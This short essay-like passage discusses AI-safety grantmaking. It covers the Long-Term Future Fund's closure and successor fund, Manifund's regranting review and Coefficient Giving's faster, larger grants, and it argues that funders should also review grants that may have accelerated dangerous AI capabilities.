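The LTFF's managers decided to close the fund in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's head says the managers had more valuable things to do, and that many of the grants they liked best created legal risks for the charity that hosted the fund. The post doesn't identify the fund's best or worst grants. The head attributes the track record mostly to "particular people's judgement", which is why the new team will use a different name. If so, the LTFF's refusal to fund EleutherAI reflects what a few people thought at the time and doesn't bind the new team.

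EA Funds plans to make the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, more open by publishing quarterly reports with examples of what the fund supported and why, starting before the end of 2026. The reports could help applicants understand the fund's decisions, but they won't reveal much about harm unless the fund also reviews old grants.

Other funders have published reviews that concentrate on successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, which gives chosen individuals money to distribute. One example is the $143,000 that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with the alignment organisation Resolution. A large success can make up for many failed grants if the failures only waste money. But it doesn't prove that a programme did more good than harm if some of its other grants sped up dangerous AI, so a funder has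 to look for those as well.

Funders are also deciding faster and about larger sums. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder has shortened its investigations and encourages grantees to consider larger budgets, including for computing. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far and about 60 times the size of its grant to EleutherAI. Larger computing budgets will let more alignment researchers train models, so Coefficient Giving's staff will have to judge the effect on capabilities more often and with less time for each decision.
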